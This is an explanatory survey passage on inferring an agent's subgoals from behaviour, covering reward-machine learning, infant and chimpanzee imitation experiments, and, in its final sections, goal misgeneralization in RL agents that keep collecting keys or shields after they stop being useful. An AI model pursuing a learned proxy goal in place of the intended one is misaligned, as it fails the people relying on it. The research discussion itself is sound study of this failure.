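Temporal logic describes which complete runs are acceptable, whereas a reward machine tracks how far the agent has got. The standard example is a patrol through four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable RL* first presents it as a short program with one variable, which starts at 0. The variable becomes 1 when the agent is in room A, 2 when it then reaches B and 3 when it then reaches C. When the agent then reaches D, the program gives a reward of 1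 and resets the variable to 0. The corresponding reward machine has four nodes, one for each value of the variable, connected by arrows labelled with the room names.

The node serves as a memory. An agent in room B cannot tell from its position whether to go on to C or back to A, because that depends on whether it has already visited A. An observer sees only the agent's movements, not the node, and has to infer how many stages there are and what moves the agent from one to the next.

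Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, give a method for this. They assume the learner sees the agent's position and the label of each place, but neither the rewards nor the machine's node. Their central observation is that if agents behave differently at the same position, their histories must have led to different nodes. For example, two agents may be on the same square of room B. One came from A and heads for C, while the other started in B and heads for A, which it has not yet visited. The machine must therefore be in one node after the history "A, B" and in another after "B".

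The method collects every such pair of histories up to a chosen length. It then uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each possible arrow gets one variable, so a machine with four nodes and four labels has 64. The conditions are that every node has exactly one outgoing arrow for each label, and that the two histories in each pair end at different nodes. An optional condition keeps the machine at the same node when a label repeats, which suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room. The search starts with one node and adds more until a machine meets the conditions. Finally, the method finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

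This can only identify a machine up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same action probabilities in every state, after every sequence of labels that the environment can produce, so no situation in that environment distinguishes them. Policy equivalence is stricter than observational equivalence, which covers only what someone recorded.

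Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a learner needs only histories of length up to |S| × u², where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side. The agent's state, the true machine's node and the candidate's node can form at most |S| × u² combinations. A longer history must therefore visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. So if any pair of histories can show that the candidate is wrong, a pair within the limit can too.

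For the patrol on a four-by-four grid, the limit on history length is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, all of them the true one with the three later nodes renamed. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, they used histories of length 9, because the shortest way to the last stage goes through the hallway twice.

These results assume that the learner knows the exact probability of each action after each history. With a finite set of demonstrations, it can only estimate these probabilities, so two histories may seem to lead to different behaviour by chance. The method therefore uses a pair of histories only when the difference is large compared with the statistical uncertainty. The amount of data needed depends on the number of actions. With nine actions, a 5% error limit and an observed difference half the largest possible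 size, the learner needs about 80 visits to the same state after each history. Histories that a demonstrator rarely produces may never reach that number.

### Stacking blocks while avoiding a configuration

The block-stacking experiments show the effect of such gaps. A robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, which allows 60 arrangements. Each of its nine actions is a choice of which pile to take a block from and which to put it on. In the first task, the robot must build three particular stacks in a fixed order. In the second, it must build one stack and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Shehab and colleagues generated demonstrations of up to 20 steps and counted the three-node machines that fitted them. The solver can swap the names of the two later nodes, so each machine appears as two solutions.

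| Demonstrations | Solutions, three stacks in order | Solutions, two stacks and a forbidden one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the first task, 100,000 demonstrations failed to rule out one rival machine, which differs from the true one in a single transition. If a robot has built the first and second stacks and then comes across the first stack again, it stays in the last stage under the true machine but drops back a stage under the rival. So if someone rearranged the blocks into the first stack at that point, a robot using the true machine would go on to the third stack, while one using the rival would rebuild the second. A million demonstrations included enough accidental returns to the first stack to rule out the rival.

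The second task is harder. The true machine has four nodes: the start, the first stack built, the task finished and the task spoiled. Once the task is finished, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random. Because the behaviour is the same in both nodes, no pair of histories can distinguish "finished" from "spoiled".

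The solver therefore found a smaller, three-node machine in which building the second stack and passing through the forbidden arrangement both lead to the same final node. This machine can still represent the robot's preference for finishing the task, because the arrows into the final node can have different rewards. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100, so a single reward of 100 for the second stack gives the same incentive.

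The merger is harmless for choosing actions in this task, and would remain so with an extra pile if the labels and discount factor stayed the same, because the true machine also makes everything after the end irrelevant. (With a discount factor of 0.5, the endless stream of rewards would total only 2, and a reward of 100 would no longer match it.) The merger matters when something else depends on how the task ended. If an engineer adds a packing step after the final node, the robot will pack both spoiled and good stacks. A factory that counts visits to that node as successes will have wrong figures from the start.

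When the solver was free to use four nodes, it found more than 1,000 solutions for histories of length 8. Shehab and colleagues take this as a sign that identifying the true four-node machine requires longer histories. Longer histories may rule out some of the other solutions, but they can't identify the true machine, because the robot moves at random in both final nodes. A machine that moves from "spoiled" to "finished" on some label will therefore fit histories of any length. A learner could tell the two nodes apart only if the demonstrator had some reason to act differently after a success than after a failure.

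The four solutions in the table point to another ambiguity, with more direct consequences. Besides the three-node machine, they include one in which the forbidden arrangement has no effect once the first stack is built. If someone then nudges the blocks into that arrangement, a robot with this machine still goes on to build the second stack. If the arrangement was forbidden because it crushes the bottom block, the finished stack will have a crushed block in it. Neither a thousand demonstrations nor a million ruled out this machine.

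Shehab and colleagues found that the learner lacked evidence comparing two kinds of history. In both, the robot builds the first stack and later returns to it, but in one it passes through the forbidden arrangement in between. After that history the robot should move at random, and after the other it should work towards the second stack. Both histories are possible within 20 steps, but a robot that moves at random seldom returns to the first stack. A few hundred recordings that deliberately began with these histories would probably have supplied the evidence that was missing from a million ordinary ones.

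Shehab and colleagues collected a million runs of a simulated two-joint arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in turn. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs that the method flagged as different were errors, and no machine could satisfy all the flagged pairs. A version of the search that satisfies as many pairs as possible left two machines. The researchers got the same two when they used the true machine to remove the errors by hand, so the remaining ambiguity in this test came from what the runs covered, not from the noise.

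They also used 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze with a water port. In the only machine with at most two nodes that fitted the recordings, the mice go for water first and then explore or return home. This order is plausible for thirsty mice, but the machine predicted their individual moves poorly. By the researchers' measure, the policy from the recovered rewards was 2.66 away from the mice's actual policy, compared with 2.97 for random movement. One of the three-node machines scored 2.71, so the fit gives little reason to prefer two stages to three.

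### Choosing which histories to ask about

If the missing evidence consists of a few particular histories, a learner can look for them instead of waiting for them to appear. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) develop a method for this in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. They also make the problem harder by dropping the labels. In the earlier work, the learner was told which squares belonged to room A. Here it is given only the squares, so the solver has to find the rooms and the machine together. The limit on history length is still |S| × u².

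The method starts with short histories, which leave many candidate machines. It then looks for pairs of slightly longer histories that end on the same square and split the candidates as evenly as possible between those that put the pair in one node and those that put it in two. It queries the expert on how they would act after each history in the pair. If the actions differ, the method discards every candidate that put the pair in one node. If the actions are the same, it discards nothing, because an agent can act the same way at two different stages. The method then moves on to histories one step longer.

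In a warehouse task, a robot on a four-by-four grid had to go back and forth between a pickup square and a drop-off square while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. Complete histories of length 9 identified the machine and the meaning of every square, apart from the names. The selective method began at length 3, where more than 150,000 candidates fitted, and kept 10,000. When it compared 100 candidates at a time, it reached the correct answer by length 12 in all 15 trials. With 50 at a time, it needed length 18. A baseline that queried random pairs had found nothing useful by length 20.

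The patrol task shows how much work the selection saves.

| Patrol task | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs that must end at different nodes | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average run time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With 200 candidates compared at a time, almost 97% of 30 trials reached the correct answer by length 13, and with 100 candidates about 83% did. Asking random questions still left an average of 378 candidates. The faster method saved less time than memory because about two-thirds of its run time went to solving the initial problem with all histories up to length 6.

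A habitual demonstrator can answer these questions. In the table-setting case, the equivalent would be to give the person a table where the bowl is already on the placemat and watch what they do with the plate. If the bowl has to stand on the plate, they lift the bowl and slide the plate underneath. If the order was a habit, they put the plate down beside the bowl. The person would never have put the bowl down first on their own, and they can respond to this setup without knowing that they have a habit.

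Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundational step and not yet a practical system. The method needs a small number of discrete states and exact knowledge of how the expert would act after any queried history, whereas a real teacher could only provide examples. It stops only when all the remaining candidates are the same machine under different names. They note that this condition may be stricter than necessary, and that the method could stop earlier if all the candidates were policy-equivalent. In the task with the forbidden stack, a search with four nodes would never meet the current condition, because no query can rule out the candidates that confuse "finished" with "spoiled".

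### A changed environment can break the equivalence

Even a learner that stops at the right point has a guarantee for only one environment. Suppose rooms A, B and C lie in a row, with B in the middle, and a guard walks from A to C and back all night. One machine has two stages, visiting A and then C. Another has three, visiting A, then B, then C. Both give the same reward at the end. Room B is a bottleneck, like the doorway in the maze, so every possible walk earns the same rewards at the same moments under both machines. The machines are therefore policy-equivalent, and a learner can't tell them apart using longer histories or well-chosen questions unless the building changes.

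A new door between A and C makes the two decompositions produce different routes, as a second opening did in the maze. The search described above would have chosen the two-stage machine because it tries small machines first. Preferring small machines is a reasonable way to avoid inventing stages, and it gives the right result if the guard only cared about A and C. But if the guard was there to check on B, the robot stops checking it once the door opens. Watching the guard in a second building with a different layout could have shown whether B mattered.

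## How infants and children interpret a demonstrated detour or extra step

A guard who always passes through room B may want to visit the room or may have no other route. Infants face the same ambiguity when they watch someone act in a roundabout way. Since the 1990s, developmental psychologists have studied how infants resolve it, often by showing them an action that an obstacle makes necessary and then removing the obstacle.

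### A jump with nothing to jump over

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The method works because infants look less and less at a repeated scene and look longer again when something surprises them. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the rectangle. In one new scene the small circle jumped as before, though nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

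Two decompositions fit the original animation. In the direct one, the only subgoal is to reach the large circle by the shortest open route. In the jump-first one, the small circle has to rise to the top of its arc before it heads for the large circle. Both lead to a jump when the rectangle is there, so repeating the animation could not distinguish them, but showing the small circle's approach once without the rectangle would have.

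The infants looked longer at the jump over nothing, even though it was the more familiar movement. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003) note in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* that the straight path did not revive the infants' interest, although it was new to them. Both responses fit the direct decomposition. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same pattern in nine-month-olds. They explain it with a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

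This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is efficient. The assumption alone doesn't favour either decomposition, because jumping over a real rectangle is efficient under both. The preference for a single goal must have another source, perhaps a bias towards simpler explanations like the one that favoured goal-only in the maze. The assumption does imply that a circle whose only goal is to reach the other circle should stop jumping in the new scene.

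Observers can also use the assumption to work out what the scene contains. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner and Carey, 2005) describes a 2003 study by Csibra and colleagues in which infants saw an object jump as it passed behind a screen and inferred that the screen hid a barrier. Someone who sees an apparently pointless jump can therefore keep the assumption by inferring either a subgoal or an unseen obstacle.

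However, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) point out in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* that infants only need to tell normal from abnormal behaviour to produce these looking times. Goal-directed agents seldom take detours, so a pointless jump looks odd even to an infant who has not worked out what this particular circle is doing.

A related test swaps two objects instead of removing an obstacle. Király and colleagues describe an experiment by Amanda Woodward in which a hand repeatedly grasped one of two toys, a bear or a ball, always in the same place. These grasps fit both "reach for that place" and "reach for that toy". Woodward then swapped the toys, and infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the new toy, which suggests that they had treated the toy as the goal.

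Woodward found no such effect for less familiar actions, such as laying the back of the hand on a toy. Király and colleagues repeated the test with an unfamiliar hand action that produced an obvious result, and young infants did treat the toy as the goal. They propose that infants need cues to see an action as goal-directed, such as a visible change in the object or an actor who varies the approach when the situation changes. Infants therefore have little reason to look for a goal when a demonstrator always makes the same movement with no obvious result.

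### The lamp and the chimney

Infants' own actions are more informative than where they look. *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) starts from an older finding by Andrew Meltzoff. He showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, 67% of them did the same, though they could have used their hands.

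In the new study, 27 infants of that age watched three demonstrations with a touch-sensitive lamp. In both conditions, the adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 14 infants, she held it around herself with both hands, and for the other 13, she let it hang from her shoulders and kept her hands visibly free. When the infants came back a week later, they had the lamp in front of them and their hands free.

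The rival decompositions are "get the light on by the easiest means" and "touch the lamp with the forehead to get the light on". When the adult's hands are occupied with a blanket, both predict a head touch, so the demonstration favours neither and the infant is left with whatever preference they had before. When her hands are free, the first predicts that she will use a hand instead. If she departs from the predicted action one time in ten, as in the watering example, a head touch with free hands favours the second by nine to one.

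The infants' choices broadly followed this reasoning. Schwier and colleagues give the researchers' final figures, published in 2002, as 69% of infants imitating the head touch after seeing free hands and 21% after seeing occupied hands. The 2001 report gives 75% and 27%, but its counts of imitators and non-imitators match the later figures.

Neither decomposition fully describes the infants who copied. Every infant in the study pressed the lamp by hand at least once. Nine of the 12 who used their head had already lit the lamp by hand, so they evidently knew that the head touch was unnecessary to light it. The researchers suggest that these infants may have wanted to remind the adult of her funny action, or to find out what advantage it had. In the second case, the efficiency assumption would have led them to experiment rather than settle on an explanation.

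Schwier and colleagues ran a similar test with 32 infants aged 12 months. An adult made a toy dog walk up to the door of a house and then enter through the chimney. For half the infants, the door was locked, so the chimney was the only way in. For the other half, the door was open. The door was always open when the infants had their turn. After the open-door demonstration, 81% of the infants used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with 44% after the locked-door demonstration (p = 0.03, one-tailed).

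When the door is locked, a demonstration of the dog going down the chimney fits both "dog in the house" and "dog through the chimney" as the subgoal, and infants who saw this leaned towards the first. When the door is open, the same demonstration is evidence for the second. But the two groups of infants differed only on the second trial, after the whole demonstration had been repeated. Infants who used both routes in one trial always tried the door first, just as most of those who imitated the lamp demonstration had first used a hand.

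### Disputes about the lamp result

Fewer infants may copy an adult in a blanket for motor reasons unrelated to efficiency. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) summarises a model in which infants copy an action if the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has an effect. An adult clutching a blanket holds her body differently from an infant leaning forward with free arms, so on this account infants could copy her less without considering her reasons. Harold Bekkering worked on both the original lamp study and this alternative. Buttelmann and Zmyj argue that the experimental results behind the model have other explanations too.

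Another possibility is that the odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracted the infants. The experiments in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) first reproduced the original difference. The researchers then let another group get used to the blanket before the demonstration, for five minutes according to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft. These infants imitated the head touch as often as those who saw free hands. In another condition, the adult's hands were free but the researchers added a distraction.

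*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports a test in which covering the adult's hands made no significant difference. The share who copied the head touch in each experiment was:

| Lamp experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király, final figures | 69% of 13 | 21% of 14 |
| *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation'*, original conditions | 71% of 14 | 29% of 14 |
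| Same study, infants used to the blanket | – | 73% of 15 |
| Same study, added distraction | 53% of 15 | – |
| *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants* | 40% of 10 | 50% of 20 |

Moritz Daum, who led the research group behind the distraction study, concludes in the press release that the results rule out rational thinking as the reason for selective imitation at this age. That conclusion seems too strong. The result for infants used to the blanket is hard to reconcile with the efficiency account, but the drop from 71% to 53% under distraction could easily be chance in groups this small. In the 2001 study, 11 infants did not copy the adult whose hands were occupied. Six of them pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, which suggests that they remembered what she had done.

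The chimney experiment also counts against both alternatives, because it involved no blanket and the adult moved the dog in the same way whether the door was open or locked. Efficiency therefore remains a good explanation of the chimney result, subject to the reservation about the first trial, but the cause of the lamp result is still in doubt.

### When the end of the action is visible

Efficiency can't be the only thing infants take into account. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) describe an imitation game in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. The mouse ended up either in a toy house or at the same spot with no house. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually just put the mouse inside, which fits a decomposition where the subgoal is to get the mouse to that spot. They copied the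 hopping and the sounds when there was no house, as if hopping there were itself a subgoal.

The game did not require the mouse to hop, so an efficient adult who only wanted it in the house would have moved it there directly. Infants who strictly assumed efficiency would therefore have copied the hopping in both conditions. Instead, the infants seem to have explained the whole action by its conspicuous result when there was one, and to have treated the movement as the goal only when there was no such result.

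This is hard to reconcile with the chimney experiment, where most infants copied an unnecessary route even though the dog also ended up in a house. Perhaps they did so because the adult had tapped on the open door and made the dog pause in front of it, which made the choice of the chimney look deliberate. To get infants to copy the hopping, an adult could have made it look equally deliberate by first sliding the mouse halfway to the house, then going back and starting again with a hop.

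### Needless steps on an opaque and a clear box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) varied what the learner could see instead of what the demonstrator had to do. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box, pushed a tool into the hole underneath, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. The first two steps were useless because a barrier under the top hole kept the tool away from the reward. The box had opaque walls in one version and clear walls, which showed the barrier, in the other.

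The two rival decompositions are "top hole, then front hole" and "front hole only." With the opaque box, the step at the top hole might release something inside, so a learner who trusts the demonstrator has a reason to include it. With the clear box, the learner can see that this step doesn't help get the reward.

The 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six, lived in a sanctuary in Uganda. Half used the opaque box first, and half the clear one. The researchers measured what share of each animal's tool insertions went into the top hole:

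| Order | Opaque box, median | Clear box, median |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Clear box first | 8% | 0% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box acted as if the top step were necessary and mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole when the walls became opaque. This second group used what it had learned from the clear box to interpret an ambiguous demonstration, much as a robot might after watching the guard in a second building. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not (median 80% correct) and a box without a barrier in the way (75%), so they probably understood why the top step failed.

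Horner and Whiten also tested 16 children aged three and a half to almost five, with a sticker as the reward. The children copied the useless steps on both boxes. In another 2005 study, *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, chimpanzees likewise reproduced mainly results, while children often reproduced the actions.

The chimpanzees did not necessarily understand the box better than the children did. Horner and Whiten suggest that children are more responsive to cultural conventions, and perhaps attend differently to a demonstrator's actions, results and goals. The experimenters meant the game to test whether children could spot an irrelevant step, but other children in a pilot study told the experimenter that they thought it was about copying her, and were eager to show how well they could do it. For a child who understands the game this way, the top step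 is a subgoal even though it doesn't help get the sticker.

For the main test, the experimenter therefore left the room while each child used the box. This makes it less likely that children copied her to impress her, but they may still have been playing a copying game. The clear box shows whether the top step helps release the sticker, but not whether the adult wanted the child to do it anyway. A demonstration in which she sometimes skipped that step would have been more informative about what she wanted.

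### When passing something is a coincidence

Adults also have to decide whether a step was deliberate, and their judgements can be close to a formal model's predictions. In the study by Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum mentioned in the maze example, people watched a worker in a simulated warehouse with nine items and three destinations. Each job had one or more lists of one to three items that the worker had to deliver. The worker could also pick up an extra item, but only if it added no steps to the path.

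The researchers taught 29 adults these rules, showed them eight paths for each of 22 jobs, and asked how many lists each job had and what was on them. A detour to an item was strong evidence that the item was on a list. Some jobs had no detours, because every listed item lay on a shortest route to the destination.

Such jobs differ from the doorway problem because some equally short routes avoid the item. If only half of those routes pass it, a worker who doesn't need the item will pass it on eight paths in a row by chance only once in 256 times, so eight passes suggest that the worker needs it. A doorway lies on every route, so a worker would pass it all eight times whether or not they needed it. In one job with two single-item lists and no detours, participants correctly identified both items.

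The researchers' model assumes that workers plan approximately efficient routes through an unknown sequence of subgoals. It uses Bayesian inference to decide how many item lists are needed to explain all the paths together. They compared its answers with the share of participants who chose each list, and did the same for three alternatives:

| Model | How it infers lists | Correlation with people |
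|---|---|---|
| Full model | efficient planning, with lists shared across paths | 0.973 |
| Independent | efficient planning, each path judged separately | 0.644 |
| Copy | every item on a path counts as intended | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | share of paths that contain the list | 0.267 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much people gained from considering the paths together. Each path suggests its own list when judged separately, and the independent model ended up with more lists than it needed. In another simulation, a helper that learned subgoals with the full model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists, even after seeing few paths.

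The fit of 0.973 is high, but participants had learned in training that workers add items only when doing so requires no extra steps. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason well from an efficiency assumption. It is weaker evidence that they would assume the same of a stranger in a real warehouse, who might take a longer route to talk to a colleague.

### Scoring task programs with a planner

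Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, apply the idea to a simulated robot that moves coloured shapes around a table. The system represents each explanation of a demonstration as a short program that turns any starting scene into an ordered list of subgoals. It infers the program in a loop:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, watches the demonstration and proposes several programs.
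2. A planner works out good ways to carry out each program in the demonstrated scene, and how much each would cost in distance and in picking things up and putting them down.
3. The system gives a program a higher score if the demonstrated plan would have been a low-cost way to carry it out. The probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost.
4. The vision-language model sees the scores and proposes better programs.

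With the researchers' settings, an unnecessary pick-up and put-down makes a plan about 3,000 times less likely than the same plan without it, before counting the extra distance. This lets the system distinguish a forced step from an intended one. In one example, the demonstrator moves a green circle out of the way before taking an odd-coloured shape to the top-right corner. The planner finds that the circle was blocking the path, so moving it need not be a subgoal. The green circle corresponds to the rectangle in the infant experiment.

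Zandonati and colleagues defined 35 tasks and tested the learned programs in new scenes with different objects. On the 25 easier tasks, with three demonstrations, the system succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 22% for the same vision-language model without the scoring loop. On the ten harder tasks, the system identified the intended program more than 3.5 times as often as the model alone.

The planner can't distinguish between programs that require the same movements. For the task "move the smallest object to the centre", the first demonstration scene contained one triangle, which was also the only orange object and the smallest. After this demonstration, all ten of the system's candidate programs were wrong. The system placed nearly all its confidence in programs that moved the triangle, the orange objects or the orange triangle. The demonstrated movement is exactly as efficient under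 each of these as under the true program, so only the vision-language model's prior could make one more probable than another. After demonstrations in two more scenes, the system placed nearly all its confidence in the correct program.

A robot can also succeed in new scenes with the wrong program. The system's success rates were consistently higher than its rates of identifying the intended program, because it sometimes learned a rule that was too specific. If the task is to move an object to either top corner, a robot that always uses the top-right corner succeeds until something blocks that corner.

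People who watched the same videos also struggled with a single example. A person who has seen one triangle move to the centre has no better way than the system to know that its size mattered. In an informal survey, Zandonati and colleagues asked 24 people to describe each task in words, and discarded one person's answers because of a misunderstanding. The system identified the intended task more often after three demonstrations than people did after one. When both had three demonstrations, people did better.

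## Keys and chests: a game agent that collects more keys than it needs

People and robots that learn by watching can mistake a necessary step for something the demonstrator wanted. An agent trained by reward instead of demonstrations can make a similar mistake and keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. It was the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022.

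The game Keys and Chests is based on an idea from Matthew Barnett. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests, and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

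In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it headed for the keys it already had, which the game shows in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to collect them.

An appendix plots the agent's average return, or total reward per run, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This gap doesn't measure the mistake exactly, so the agent's route is better evidence. An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer, and that limit may differ between the two sets of mazes.

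### Keys as a means or as an end

Two decompositions fit most of what the agent did in training. In the first, keys are a means of opening chests, so the agent collects one only when it needs it. In the second, keys are worth collecting for their own sake, and the agent opens a chest when there is no key to fetch or the chest is on its way.

| Situation | In training? | Keys as a means | Keys as an end |
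|---|---|---|---|
| No key in hand | yes | go to a key | go to a key |
| Last key in hand, chests left | yes | go to a chest | go to a chest |
| One key in hand, next key closer than any chest | yes | usually go to the key | go to the key |
| One key in hand, a chest closer than the next key | yes | usually go to the chest | go to the key |
| Enough keys in hand for every chest left, more keys in the maze | no | go to a chest | go to a key |

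The last situation can't arise in training. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, the agent needs every key to open as many chests as possible, but in a maze with ten keys and five chests, five keys are surplus.

The fourth situation occurs in training, so the two decompositions are only approximately equivalent, but the wrong choice there reduces the return very little. Koch and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with one key in hand. A chest is two steps to its left, a second key is four steps to its right, and a second chest is two steps beyond that key. The best plan is to open the left chest first, which brings rewards at steps 2 and 10. An agent that fetches the key first gets its rewards at steps 6 and 14, so its discounted return is about 0.4% lower.

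Even a detour for surplus keys can have little effect on the return. If a third key replaces the chest on the right, the best plan is to open the left chest at step 2. An agent that first collects both keys on the right opens that chest at step 14, and its return is about 1.2% lower. The serious losses come when the agent runs out of time or gets stuck trying to pick up its own inventory.

Including mazes with more keys than chests in training would have covered the situation that was missing. But because the detours affect the agent's performance so little, a handful of such mazes might not have changed its behaviour.

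### Reward instead of demonstrations

The rival decompositions here describe a policy that training produced in an agent that was not inferring anyone's subgoals. In the earlier cases, they were explanations of someone else's behaviour. The question now is which of them predicts what the agent will do next.

Koch and colleagues compare the problem to the "experimental" ambiguity that Amin and Singh found in inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions may fit the same record of an agent's situations, actions and rewards, yet would lead to different behaviour in other situations. The comparison works well for CoinRun, where the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level together, so the reward could be for either.

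It works less well for Keys and Chests, because the record shows a reward of 0 for every key and a positive reward for every opened chest. A learner inferring the reward function from this record would know after one key that keys give no reward. Someone who watched a skilled player in the same mazes without seeing the score would find this much harder to work out.

The agent's training method makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected, including later reward. In the training mazes, each extra key let the agent open one more chest, so picking it up increased future reward. The agent probably learned that keys are valuable, which was true in every maze it had seen, but not that their value depends on how many chests are left.

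An agent trained by reward also produces much of its own data, so by exploring it may come across a situation that distinguishes the decompositions, whereas recordings of a person with a fixed habit may never include one. In this game exploration could not help, because no sequence of moves in a training maze produces a surplus key. More training mazes of the same kind would not have helped either, just as extra recordings would not help in the watering example.

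### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another agent that learned to treat a means as an end. Its Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to focus on collecting shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

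One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between the best policy and always preferring shields. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps had seen the grid without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

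As in Keys and Chests, the rewards were clear, since shields never earned a point. But here the only change for the test was to let the game run longer, and the agent created the new situation itself by doing well against the monsters.

Koch and colleagues built Keys and Chests to illustrate a shift in which something useful stops being scarce, and they use human appetite as a comparison. A taste for high-calorie food helped people survive and have children when food was scarce, but it often leads to obesity where such food is plentiful.

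### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Both research groups count these cases as goal misgeneralization, but they define it differently. In the first version of their paper, Koch and colleagues apply the term when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective. They say that an agent has an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does, even if the agent doesn't represent the objective internally.

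The published version makes this more precise by comparing two ways of explaining a route, as the work of an agent or of a device. An agent in this sense has a goal and mostly takes the best action towards it, with some probability ε of a random action instead. A device is a fixed rule that links what is directly in front of it to an action. For a route τ, the probability under the agent explanation is

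P(τ | agent) = average over goals R of ∫₀¹ P(τ | R, ε) dε

and the probability under the device explanation has the same form, with an average over rules instead of goals. The better the agent explanation does by comparison, the more goal-directed the route is. A device can move in a straight line or turn at a wall, but only by chance will it change direction in the open to reach a particular square.

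Koch and colleagues set up this comparison with artificial routes in a 20-by-20 grid. A route representing goal misgeneralization goes straight to the old goal after the real one has moved. A route representing a capability failure moves at random unless it crosses a familiar path, which it then follows to the goal.

To apply the test to Keys and Chests, someone would have to add "collect keys" to the list of possible goals, because a list of squares in the maze would not include it. The choice of devices also matters, because the trained network had no memory and so was itself a fixed rule for turning a picture of the whole maze into an action. It counts as an agent only because the devices in the comparison receive much less information. With suitable lists of goals and devices, its detours to keys it didn't need would probably look goal-directed, and since its reward was low, it would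 meet the definition.

Rohin Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reward. They require three things in the new situation:

- The system has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They provisionally call a system capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal without tuning.

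The Keys and Chests agent seems to meet all three conditions. It could still navigate the test mazes and open chests, so brief training in mazes with surplus keys would probably have corrected its behavior. Its detours fit the goal of collecting all the keys but not that of opening chests as quickly as possible. The first condition most needs an experimental test. If the agent had learned no faster in the new mazes than an untrained one, Rohin Shah and colleagues would call the result a capability failure, but it could still count as goal misgeneralization under the agent-and-device test.

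The runs in which the agent chased the keys displayed in its own inventory are harder to classify. The agent gained no keys, so "collect keys" no longer describes these runs well. "Go to anything that looks like a key" describes them well, but an engineer might reasonably call that a failure to read the screen. Whether such a run counts depends on how odd a goal the definition allows.

### How a few exceptions changed the CoinRun agent

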